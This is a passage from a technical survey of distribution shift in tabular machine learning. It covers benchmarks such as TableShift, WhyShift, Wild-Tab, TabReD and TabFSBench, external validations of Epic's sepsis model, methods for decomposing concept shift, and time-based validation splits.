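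The selection may also have favoured one kind of label shift. In all 15 tasks, the outcome that was more common in the source is less common in the target, which lowers the accuracy of a model that favours that outcome. If the splits had been chosen without regard to accuracy, one would expect the opposite shift about as often. The median gap of 5.1 points therefore comes from shifts that were picked because they lower accuracy, and the loss on a typical new population may well be smaller.

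Some of the smaller gaps are also uncertain. For example, the voting gap is 2.58 points with a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is not clearly different from zero.

Newer models still show these gaps. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift datasets and found that all nine performed worse out of distribution than in distribution. Models that did better in distribution still tended to do better out of distribution.

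### Errors in predicted numbers

TableShift covers only yes/no outcomes. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) has three datasets with numerical outcomes, two on the power consumption of cargo ships and one on air temperature. The ship datasets, one simulated and one real, each have about half a million rows and ten inputs, and the target differs from the source in wind speed. The weather dataset has more than four million rows and 123 weather features, and the target differs in climate. The table shows the average absolute error of a multilayer perceptron with ordinary training.

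| Dataset | Error, source conditions | Error, target conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated | 875 kW | 933 kW | 6.6% |
| Ship power, real | 996 kW | 1,577 kW | 58.3% |
| Air temperature | 1.35 °C | 1.74 °C | 28.6% |

Both test sets come from later dates than the training rows, so the increases in error exclude any loss due to time alone. A rise in average error, like a loss of accuracy, may only mean that the outcome is harder to predict in the new conditions, so the figures don't show how much of the extra error a better model could have avoided.

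Validating on a single unfamiliar population may not show how much accuracy a model will lose on another. In Wild-Tab, Kolesnikov had validation rows from shifted conditions for both ship datasets, and the network's errors were lower on those rows than under familiar conditions. On the real ship data, the error was 628 kW on the shifted validation rows and 1,002 kW on the familiar ones, but 1,577 kW on the shifted test rows. None of the nine specialised training methods in the benchmark clearly beat ordinary training.

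These results all come from neural networks. *Rethinking GA2Ms* instead compares LightGBM with an additive model, which sums smooth curves for single columns and products of such curves for pairs of columns. It removes connected regions from the interior of 40 regression datasets, trains the models on the remaining rows, and tests them on the removed ones. A search algorithm looks for regions that are progressively harder for the models.

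The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006). This fits how the two kinds of model behave where they have no data. A smooth curve continues across a hole, while a tree's output stays flat until the next split. The result is evidence that the family of model matters, but it doesn't estimate how much performance models lose in practice, because the relation between inputs and outcome was the same inside the holes as outside them and the search was designed to make the test hard.

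### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The ROC-AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

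At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. These figures imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a system that never raised an alert.

The drop in ROC-AUC reflects more than the change in population, because the two evaluations measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The study shows that Epic's figure was a poor guide to the model's usefulness in Michigan, but not how much of the shortfall came from Michigan's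 patients. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with ROC-AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses boosted trees and lets each health system adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

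| Health system | Sepsis rate | ROC-AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients better at Emory and MetroHealth, where sepsis more often began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, whose patients tend to be more complex. The hospitals' thresholds also differ greatly. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and the ROC-AUC would not have shown this.

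The second version clearly improves on the first, which had ROC-AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the second version's alerts could have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. All four systems had also adjusted the second version to their own records before using it, so the study does not show how the unadjusted version would perform at a new hospital.

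## When the same inputs lead to different outcomes

A new row can match thousands of training rows in every column and still have a different outcome. This happens under concept shift, where p(y|x) changes. The usual explanation is that something not recorded in the table affects the outcome and has changed.

### Columns that the table lacks

In the lending example, 60% of high-debt applicants default. Suppose that savings matter too, but the lender has never asked about them. In Ohio, 40% of high-debt applicants have savings. Those with savings default 30% of the time, and those without default 80% of the time, so the overall rate is

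0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%

In Texas, 90% of high-debt applicants have savings, which protect against default exactly as they do in Ohio. The overall rate there is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%

The best prediction for a high-debt applicant therefore changes from default to repayment, although two people with the same debt and the same savings are equally likely to default in either state. In general, if c is the missing column,

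p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) p(c|x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. A change in p(c|x) can change p(y|x) even if p(y|x,c) stays the same.

If the lender did record savings, the move to Texas would be a covariate shift, and the best rule in both states would be to predict repayment for high-debt applicants with savings and default for those without. Whether a change counts as concept shift thus depends on which columns the table has. An extra column won't help if its relation to the outcome changes, for example because a new law lets borrowers shield their savings from lenders.

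Cai and colleagues created such a case by leaving education out of the census records used to train the employment model that did worse in Maryland than in West Virginia. People in Maryland tend to be more educated. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with the shift, because education also helps to predict employment within a single state.

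### A limit for every training method

If the missing column stays missing, no model can do well on every possible target population without information about the target. For example, two possible target populations, A and B, could have the same distribution of inputs, but in a region of feature space that contains a share m of the rows, everyone could default in A and repay in B.

A predictor gives one answer for each row in the region, and that answer is wrong in exactly one of the two targets. Its error in A plus its error in B is therefore at least m, so at least one of the two errors is m/2 or more. If m is 20%, the error is at least 10% in one of the targets. Random answers do no better, because the chance of being wrong about a row in A and the chance of being wrong about it in B still add up to 1.

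More source rows can't remove this limit. If the source is identical to A, a model can learn to make no errors in A, but it then gets the whole region wrong in B. Unlabelled target rows don't help either, because the inputs look the same in A and B. Labelled target rows do help, and if A and B are the only possibilities, one from the region is enough to show which is real. With m at 20%, a random sample of 14 labelled target rows has a 96% chance of including at least one from the region.

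Real outcomes are less certain, but a similar trade-off applies to avoidable errors. In the lending example, high-debt applicants made up 20% of all rows, and the public scheme cut their default rate from 60% to 20%. Predicting default for all of them causes 12 points of avoidable error after the scheme starts, while predicting repayment causes 4 points before. The best compromise is to predict default for a random quarter of them, which causes 3 points of avoidable error in both periods.

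Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not always aim for a single model that works everywhere. That goal makes sense under covariate shift, but under concept shift a model may have to do worse on one population to do well on another.

### Splitting a loss between inputs and outcomes

Most real shifts change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Cai and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much of a loss comes from each. Let p(x) and q(x) be the input distributions of the source and the target. For rows with inputs x, let r_p(x) be the model's error rate in the source and r_q(x) its error rate in the target. Comparing r_p with r_q makes sense only for inputs that occur in both populations, so the method uses a shared distribution with density

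s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This density is highest where both populations have many rows, and zero where either has none. The loss is then the sum of three differences:

target error − source error = (E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p]) + (E_s[r_q] − E_s[r_p]) + (E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q])

E_s[r_p] is the average of r_p over rows distributed according to s, and the other averages follow the same pattern.

The lender's rule, for example, predicts default for high-debt applicants and repayment for everybody else. Suppose the target has far more high-debt applicants than the source, and 40% of them default, compared with 60% in the source. The rule's error rate for high-debt applicants then rises from 40% to 60%.

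| | Low-debt | High-debt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source rows, p | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target rows, q | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate in the source, r_p | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate in the target, r_q | 10% | 60% |
| pq/(p+q) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Share in the shared distribution, s | 50% | 50% |

The overall error is 16% in the source and 50% in the target. The decomposition gets from one to the other in three steps:

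| Step | Error | Loss | Remedy to consider if the loss is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| From source to shared proportions, with source outcomes | 16% to 25% | 9 points | Give more weight to source rows that resemble the target |
| From source to target outcomes, in shared proportions | 25% to 35% | 10 points | Add columns, or collect labelled target rows |
| From shared to target proportions, with target outcomes | 35% to 50% | 15 points | Collect rows of the kinds that were rare or absent in the source |

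Concept shift accounts for 10 of the 34 points, or 29%. This share depends on the mix of inputs used to compare outcomes. The change in outcomes would lower performance by only 4 points with the source's mix, but by 16 with the target's. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions changed little with the choice of shared distribution, but the alternatives they list, such as one proportional to the smaller of p and q, are also compromises between the two populations.

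An analyst can't sample from the shared distribution directly, but weighting rows from the source and target populations has the same effect. The analyst pools equal numbers of source and target rows and trains a classifier to predict which population each row came from, using only the inputs. Each source row is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target row by its estimated probability of coming from the source. In the example, the estimated probability of coming from the target is 20% for low-debt rows and 80% for high-debt rows. In the weighted source, low-debt rows therefore have a total weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and high-debt rows 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the even split in the table. The analyst also needs outcomes for some target rows, but fewer than training a new model would require.

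Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts with known causes. For the missing education column, it correctly attributed a substantial part of the loss to concept shift. In another test, they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the loss mainly to rows that were rare or absent in training, and a model trained on people of all ages reached 73%.

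A loss of accuracy can also shift from one category to the other without shrinking. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network for satellite photographs that was designed to give source and target images similar internal values. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy to changed inputs but more to changed outcomes, and was no more accurate on the target images.

### How common is concept shift?

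Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to WhyShift, a benchmark of five datasets: three from the American census, one of road accidents and one of taxi rides. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, usually training in one state or city and testing in others.

Their main result is that concept shift usually causes most of the loss, but the published paper gives two figures for how often. Among source-target pairs where XGBoost lost more than 8 points of accuracy, concept shift caused most of the loss in 80% of pairs according to the introduction, and in 87.2% according to a later section. Both passages give the number of such pairs as 169, but the appendix gives 169 as the number of all pairs in the seven main settings, regardless of loss. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does. A total of 47 also fits another published figure, that concept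 shift caused over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of pairs (33 out of 47).

The paper's breakdown for the full benchmark is more informative. It covers pairs that lost more than 5 points:

| Outcome | Difference between source and target | Pairs | Mostly concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | State | 69 | 67 |
| Same address a year earlier | State | 99 | 84 |
| Public health insurance | State | 115 | 104 |
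| Severe road accident | State | 25 | 12 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | City | 5 | 4 |
| Public health insurance | Year | 4 | 0 |

These counts exclude the artificial age shifts. They also exclude accident models trained in California, for which the paper lists 31 such pairs although there were only 13 target states. In total, concept shift dominates in 271 of 317 pairs, or 85%.

This is strong evidence about census data from different American states, which supply 283 of the pairs, but weaker evidence about tables in general. The pairs are not independent, because the same states recur, and the road accidents show no clear majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other fields, such as medicine. They also found that concept shift was mild between demographic groups. When they trained XGBoost on the largest group in each of five popular datasets and applied it to the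 smallest (white men and non-white women, in one dataset), its relative regret was small.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

### When source accuracy stops being a guide

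In Gardner and colleagues' TableShift benchmark, methods with higher source accuracy tended to have higher target accuracy. Liu and colleagues checked this trend separately for seven source-target pairs, with one point for each configuration of each method. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line through the points explains.

| Outcome | Source and target | Loss, XGBoost | Share due to concept shift | R² |
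|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address a year earlier | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
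| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 (New York) | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger, mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well for the two pairs with little concept shift and poorly for most of the others. But among the five pairs dominated by concept shift, a larger share from concept shift doesn't go with a worse fit, and the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit. Liu and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a range of shifts, so the table illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

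It does not contradict TableShift's overall trend, which partly reflects how much the 15 tasks differ in difficulty.

The ranking of methods can also change between source and target. In Mississippi (the source), a random forest was 80.2% accurate and a support vector machine 78.6%, but in Hawaii (the target), the forest fell to 72.0% and the support vector machine only to 76.9%. Choosing the model with the higher source accuracy would therefore have reduced accuracy in Hawaii by almost five points. Under the artificial age shift, by contrast, LightGBM was the most accurate of the six standard models on both populations.

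### Incomes in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues studied one pair, California and Puerto Rico, in detail. They trained XGBoost on data from 20,000 Californians to predict from nine census columns whether a person earns at least $50,000. The published chart shows an accuracy of 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 9.6 points, though its caption gives the drop as 10.3 points.

To find which people accounted for the change, the researchers trained one model on Californian rows and another on Puerto Rican rows, with both sets of rows weighted towards the shared distribution. They then fitted a shallow decision tree to the difference between the models' predictions. The leaf with large differences, which they call the risk region, contained women aged 31 or over with a college education who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.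 Using a neural network instead of XGBoost gave a similar region.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the table lacked a column for English proficiency, because such jobs need communication skills and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. They added this column from the original census survey and retrained the models on Californian data. Accuracy was then 81.5% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, a remaining drop of 1.8 points, although the caption gives it as 2.1. All 22 methods improved significantly in Puerto Rico. The column made no significant difference when the Californian models were tested on South Dakota.

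This shows that one missing column can account for most of a gap, but in Puerto Rico, both versions of the model are less accurate than simply predicting an income below $50,000 for everybody. That rule is 89.4% accurate there, because only 10.6% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or more, compared with 41.1% in California. XGBoost could have learned that rule, so the original model's relative regret was at least 166%.

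The low incomes also suggest another reason why the English column helped. If a model learns from Californian data that people with little English earn less, it will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, and its predictions will be closer to those of the rule that is right 89.4% of the time. Any column that marked most Puerto Ricans as likely low earners might have had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues claim only that language may be one cause of the shift.

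They also tried adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the 20,000 Californian ones, with five types of model. Rows from the risk region raised accuracy more than a random sample of Puerto Ricans did, but they call this result preliminary and report it only in bar charts. Finding the region also requires labelled target rows, and the case study had 4,000 rows from Puerto Rico and South Dakota. A random sample has the advantage of showing how common the outcome is. With 250 random rows, the estimated share of people earning $50,000 or more would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to show how well the simple rule works. Text is another source of information, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies language-model embeddings to the same kind of shift.

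### Concept shift and changed outcome frequencies

TableShift and WhyShift seem to disagree about why models lose accuracy. TableShift (Gardner and colleagues) links the loss to changes in how often each outcome occurs, while WhyShift (Liu and colleagues) attributes most losses to concept shift. They disagree partly because TableShift's measure of concept shift does not use the outcomes.

The two explanations also overlap, because a pure label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well. In the auditor's file from the lending example, the model's error rises from 16% to 22%. In Cai and colleagues' decomposition, the change in outcomes accounts for 4.9 of those 6 points, so 81% of the increase in error from a pure label shift is classed as concept shift. The file leaves out most repayers, and the method can't separate the effect of that omission from a real change in how people with a given debt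 behave.

WhyShift's percentages therefore combine losses from missing columns, changed behaviour and changed outcome frequencies. Distinguishing these causes matters because, after a pure label shift, an analyst who knows the new frequency of the outcome can correct the predicted probabilities without new columns or retraining. Cai and colleagues note that running the decomposition on the outcome instead of the inputs measures label shift. Running both versions on the same pairs would show how much the two explanations overlap.

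### Inputs that occur in only one population

The shared distribution gives no weight to inputs found in only one population. If the target has applicants unlike anyone in the source, the decomposition attributes the model's errors on them to changed inputs, even if debt affects default quite differently among them. WhyShift's percentages therefore measure changes in outcomes only where the two populations overlap.

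Some theoretical measures of concept shift average the difference in outcomes over all target rows. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that this average has no definite value when the target includes inputs outside the source's support. Suppose 30% of target applicants owe more than anyone in the source, and all of these applicants default. The source has no default rate for such people, so the measured concept shift could be anything from 0 to 0.3, even if nothing has changed for the other 70%.

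Chen and Xia propose comparing each source row with nearby target rows instead of identical ones. They pair the rows using optimal transport, which matches the source population to the target population so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. A small penalty on the matching guarantees a unique solution. They measure covariate shift as the total distance between partners, and concept shift as the average difference between the partners' outcome distributions. If the two populations have the same inputs and there is no penalty, each row's partner is identical to it, and the new measure equals the old one.

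Their 2026 paper, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, uses these measures to limit how large the target error can be. For absolute error, the limit is

target error ≤ source error + L × covariate shift + concept shift

where L is the fastest rate at which the model's prediction can change with its inputs. For a decision tree on numerical columns, no finite L exists, because the prediction jumps at each split. The formula therefore does not cover boosted trees.

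The new measure is always defined, but it no longer isolates changes in p(y|x). Suppose that y = 2x in both populations, every source row has x = 10, and every target row has x = 12. Paired rows have outcomes of 20 and 24, so the new concept shift is 4, even though the relation between x and y is the same. A linear model that predicts 2x makes no errors on the target, but the formula allows an error of up to 8.

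Random variation in the outcomes also inflates the estimate, because in practice it is calculated by comparing individual outcomes. If 20% of people default in both populations regardless of their inputs, two partners have different outcomes 32% of the time, and the estimated concept shift is 0.32 when the true value is zero. The 2026 paper proves an upper bound on this bias, but the bound depends on the unpredictable part of the outcome, which is often large for outcomes such as default.

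The paper tests the method on predicting the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, using a table of 9,000 enzyme mutations. Chen and Xia trained a neural network on 60 enzyme families and calculated the limit for each of the other 120. The actual errors were mostly slightly below the limits and rose with them. This supports using the method to describe a loss after the fact, but not to forecast one. Calculating the limit requires target outcomes, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Chen and Xia also conclude that concept shift between families explains why thousands of contestants failed to predict these temperatures well. That is less certain, because their estimate of concept shift also includes random variation and ordinary differences between partners.

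## Change over time and missing columns

A lender that stays in one state can still face a new target population, because applicants, prices and laws change over time. Practitioners call this drift. In gradual drift, the distribution changes a little at a time, as when house prices rise with inflation. In sudden drift, a single event such as a new law or a pandemic changes it. In seasonal drift, the distribution follows a cycle, as when restaurants take longer to cook orders every Friday evening.

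The kind of drift affects which past rows are useful. Under gradual drift, the newest rows usually resemble the near future most. After sudden drift, rows from before the change may mislead the model. Under seasonal drift, rows from last December may be a better guide to this December than rows from October.

In *Aeolus*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied the sudden change the pandemic caused in a table of American flights. They trained three models to predict late arrivals in September and October 2020, once on flights from March to August and once on flights from July and August only. Leaving out the first four months raised CatBoost's ROC-AUC from 0.606 to 0.616 and that of two neural networks from about 0.53 to 0.55. The average gain is 0.018, although the paper reports 0.023. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the pandemic, since July and August were also closest to the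 test period.

### Why random splits are too optimistic

Suppose an estate agent has a table of sales of nearly identical flats, with equal numbers sold in each quarter of 2025:

| Quarter of sale | Price |
|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 200,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 210,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 220,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 230,000 |

The agent wants to predict prices in the first quarter of 2026, which will turn out to be 240,000. A random split puts sales from every quarter in both the training and test sets. A decision tree with a column for the quarter learns each quarter's price and makes no errors on the test rows. But the split leaks future data into training. The tree predicts fourth-quarter sales after training on other fourth-quarter sales, which would not be available in real use.

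Under a time-based split, the agent trains on the first three quarters and tests on the fourth. The tree's output stays constant after the last training quarter, so it predicts 220,000, which is 10,000 too low.

| Model | Error, random split | Error, time-based split | Error in 2026 Q1, after training on all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with a column for the quarter | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model without a date column | 10,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

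Removing the date does not solve the problem, because the model then predicts its average training price for every flat. That average is in the middle of the test prices under a random split, but below every actual price in real use. Even the time-based split underestimates this model's error, because a longer training period leaves the average further behind current prices.

The result of a time-based test also depends on what happened just after the cut-off date. *Beyond IID* reduces this problem by repeating the test with several earlier cut-offs.

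### TabReD

Few public datasets allow a time-based test. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks and found data leakage in 11. One of these records demand for shared bikes, and a random split lets a model predict demand from training rows close in time to the test row. Of the datasets without such faults, 53 may contain drift, but only 15 datasets had the timestamps needed for a split by date.

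Rubachev and colleagues then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps. Four come from public competitions and cover Moscow house prices, home-insurance quotes, discount offers and loan defaults. The other four come from a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and temperatures. The median dataset has 261 columns, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks. The validation rows are always later than the training rows, and the test rows are later still.

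Boosted trees and fairly simple neural networks did best. An ensemble of MLPs with numerical embeddings, which convert each number into several values before the main network uses it, had the best average rank, 2.4. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost followed with 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4, compared with 5.0 for a plain MLP and 8.8 for a linear model. TabR and ModernNCA, which base each prediction on similar training rows, averaged only 6.0 and 5.6, although both had beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that old rows become less useful for prediction as the data drift, but they also suspect that the many noisy columns hurt these two models.

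To see how much the split matters, they tested four models on three time-based splits and three random splits of the same size. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller under the time-based splits. They think XGBoost may have exploited leaks in the random splits. They present the scores only in a chart.

Xu and colleagues give numbers for a similar comparison, with seven neural networks that predict late arrivals:

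| Model | ROC-AUC, random split | ROC-AUC, time-based split |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.671 | 0.623 |
| TabulaRNN | 0.653 | 0.559 |
| MLP | 0.645 | 0.600 |
| ResNet | 0.640 | 0.557 |
| Tangos | 0.639 | 0.616 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.623 | 0.562 |
| SAINT | 0.600 | 0.562 |

Every model scores better under the random split than under the time-based split, and the ranking changes. TabulaRNN falls from second place to sixth under the time-based split, while Tangos rises from fifth to second. This is weak evidence because the flights all date from 1 to 15 June 2024, so the time-based test covers only about three days, and one storm could lower every score. The paper's reference list also contains apparent placeholders, including an article by "John Doe and Jane Smith", which suggests that nobody checked the list carefully.

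### When error falls but the shift still does harm

A model's error can fall over time even though drift is making the model worse than it needs to be. The model in the lending example, which predicts default only for high-debt applicants, is wrong 16% of the time. Suppose the economy improves, and the default rate falls from 10% to 2% among low-debt applicants and from 60% to 40% among high-debt ones. The model's error becomes

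0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%

The best rule now predicts repayment for everybody and is wrong 9.6% of the time. A lender that monitors only the error rate would see an improvement, although 4 points of the remaining error are avoidable.

Rubachev and colleagues report that error fell as the shift grew in their loan-default data. They argue that a model trained on loans from the later period would have done better still. Cai and Ye (2025) partly tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*. They trained three neural networks on older and on newer loans from the same dataset, with the same validation and test rows. Training on the newer loans raised ROC-AUC by only 0.001 to 0.003, so using older loans seems to have done little harm over that span.

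### Which rows should choose the model?

Training a neural network takes many passes over the training rows, known as epochs. After each epoch, the training program measures the network's error on the validation rows, and at the end it keeps the version with the lowest error. The choice of validation rows therefore affects which version the user gets.

Suppose a network trained for 10 epochs has an error of 12% on rows from a month after the training period and 15% on rows from a year after it. After 30 epochs, the errors are 10% and 18%, because the network has learned details that soon go out of date. Validating on rows from a month later would select the 30-epoch version, even if the user needs predictions a year ahead.

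A drawback of TabReD's split is that models never train on the newest rows before the test period, because it reserves them for validation. Cai and Ye measured such effects separately, using three neural networks on the TabReD datasets. Improvement means the percentage rise in ROC-AUC or fall in RMSE.

| Change to the split | What stays the same | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows closer in time to the test rows | Validation and test rows | 1.62% |
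| Validation rows further in time from the training rows, as the test rows are | Training and test rows | 0.59% |
| Validation rows from before the training period instead of after it | Time gaps between the sets | −0.91% |

The benefit of newer training rows comes almost entirely from two datasets, house prices and discount offers. On the other six, the average change is close to zero. Cai and Ye note that the number of rows per day varies most in the house-price and discount-offer datasets.

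They recommend validating on the oldest rows and training on the newer ones, up to the test period. This assumes that the distribution changes about as much between the validation and training periods as it will between the training and test periods. Across 11 models, their split improved results by 2.18% on average over TabReD's. Shuffling the training and validation rows together improved them by almost the same amount, 2.17%. The test rows were always later than the rest, so this result does not justify random test splits.

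These averages also combine very different results. More than half of the plain MLP's 3.5% improvement comes from the loan-default data, where its ROC-AUC rose from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.55. Cai and Ye prefer their split to shuffling because its scores varied less between runs. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with TabReD's split, while shuffling's was 154% higher. But they shuffled the rows in three different ways and used only one version of their own split, so shuffling had an extra source of variation.

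*Beyond IID* found that random validation did worse on average than validation by time or group. The two results are compatible because *Beyond IID* validates on each time interval in turn and, for conventional models, averages the predictions of the resulting models, so the newest rows still contribute to training.

### Giving the model the date

Developers often discard timestamps, and a raw timestamp is a difficult input because every future date lies outside the training range. Cai and Ye instead convert the time t into pairs of values

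sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where the period T is a day, a week, a month or a year. A future Friday then has the same weekly values as past Fridays. The network learns how to combine these values, and an optional column with the rescaled timestamp lets it follow a steady trend.

This time embedding improved a plain MLP by 1.31%, ModernNCA by 0.30%, and an MLP with numerical embeddings by 0.01%. Using the raw timestamp made all three slightly worse, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made them worse still. The embedding therefore seems useful mainly for simple networks. Cai and Ye did not compare it with Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a pretrained model designed for drift, partly because of the computation required.

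*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) proposes another way to make a network's predictions depend on time, and reports generally competitive results with both time-based and random validation. Its claim that shifts over time in tables are mostly concept shifts may be too general, since concept shift did not cause most of the loss in any of the four pairs of years in Liu and colleagues' WhyShift benchmark.

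### Columns that change or disappear

The columns of a table can also change. A sensor may fail, a survey may drop a question, or a lender may start recording income in thousands. An income of 48,000 then becomes 48, and a tree treats every applicant like the poorest ones in its training data. A range check catches this mistake, but it could miss a switch from dollars to euros, which leaves most values within the usual range. Once someone notices the change, converting the values back fixes the problem.

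A lost column is harder to deal with, because its information is gone. Most models still need a value for it, so users often fill in the training average or, for categories, the most common value. If the lender in the running example no longer knew who had high debt, it would fill in "low debt" for everyone, and the model would always predict repayment. Accuracy would fall only from 84% to 80%, but ROC-AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

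In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in this way on 12 public datasets. They removed single columns, random sets of columns, and growing sets that began with either the most or least important column. They did not test added columns, which conventional models ignore. The table shows results for the four datasets with yes/no outcomes. Losses are percentages of each model's original accuracy, and a rank of 1 is best.

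| Model | Loss, 20% of columns missing | Loss, 60% missing | Rank, no columns missing | Rank, 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 16.1% | 30.1% | 1 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 26.1% | 3 | 23 |
| LightGBM | 6.5% | 24.9% | 5 | 22 |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 16.5% | 7 | 12 |
| TabLLM | 2.2% | 5.6% | 9 | 3 |
| MLP | 2.4% | 10.7% | 13 | 6 |
| UniPredict | 1.9% | 5.8% | 15 | 1 |
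| NODE | 0.9% | 6.1% | 22 | 16 |

Boosted trees lost more accuracy than most neural networks, perhaps because filling a missing column with a single value sends every row down the same branch wherever a tree splits on that column. CatBoost lost much less accuracy than XGBoost and LightGBM. NODE, a neural network, lost little accuracy but was one of the least accurate models to begin with.

Percentage losses in performance can make a good model look worse than it is. On the datasets with numerical outcomes, CatBoost's RMSE rose by 92% when 60% of the columns were missing. This was the largest increase of any model, but CatBoost still had the lowest error. The error with columns missing is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than the percentage increase.

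TabLLM and UniPredict, two language models adapted to tables, seem the most robust, but they handle only classification. TabLLM lost only 8% of its accuracy on the yes/no tasks when every column was missing, which is odd because all rows then look the same and no model can beat a constant rule. Either it was barely better than a constant rule with all the columns present, or its inputs still contained some information about the rows.

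Cheng and colleagues also found that performance falls more when important columns are missing. They measured importance by a column's correlation with the outcome, ignoring the sign. The summed importance of the missing columns had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss in performance. This figure partly reflects the number of missing columns, because each one adds to the sum. Tests that removed one column at a time avoid this problem, and they also showed larger losses for columns more strongly correlated with the outcome. Removing a weakly correlated column sometimes improved performance.

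Models retrained on only the remaining columns consistently did better than the original models with filled-in values, so retraining can avoid some of the loss. The lender doesn't need new outcomes to retrain, because it can use its old table with the lost column deleted.

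## Pretrained tabular models

Most of the models discussed so far learn from a single table. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL first train on millions of other tables, so pretraining could in principle teach them how one population differs from another. This depends on what those tables contain, and usually each one describes a single, unchanging population.

### How pretraining works

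TabPFN and TabICL are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn a general method of prediction from artificial tables. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, describe how TabPFN's developers generate these tables. Pretraining repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a random causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and some random noise.
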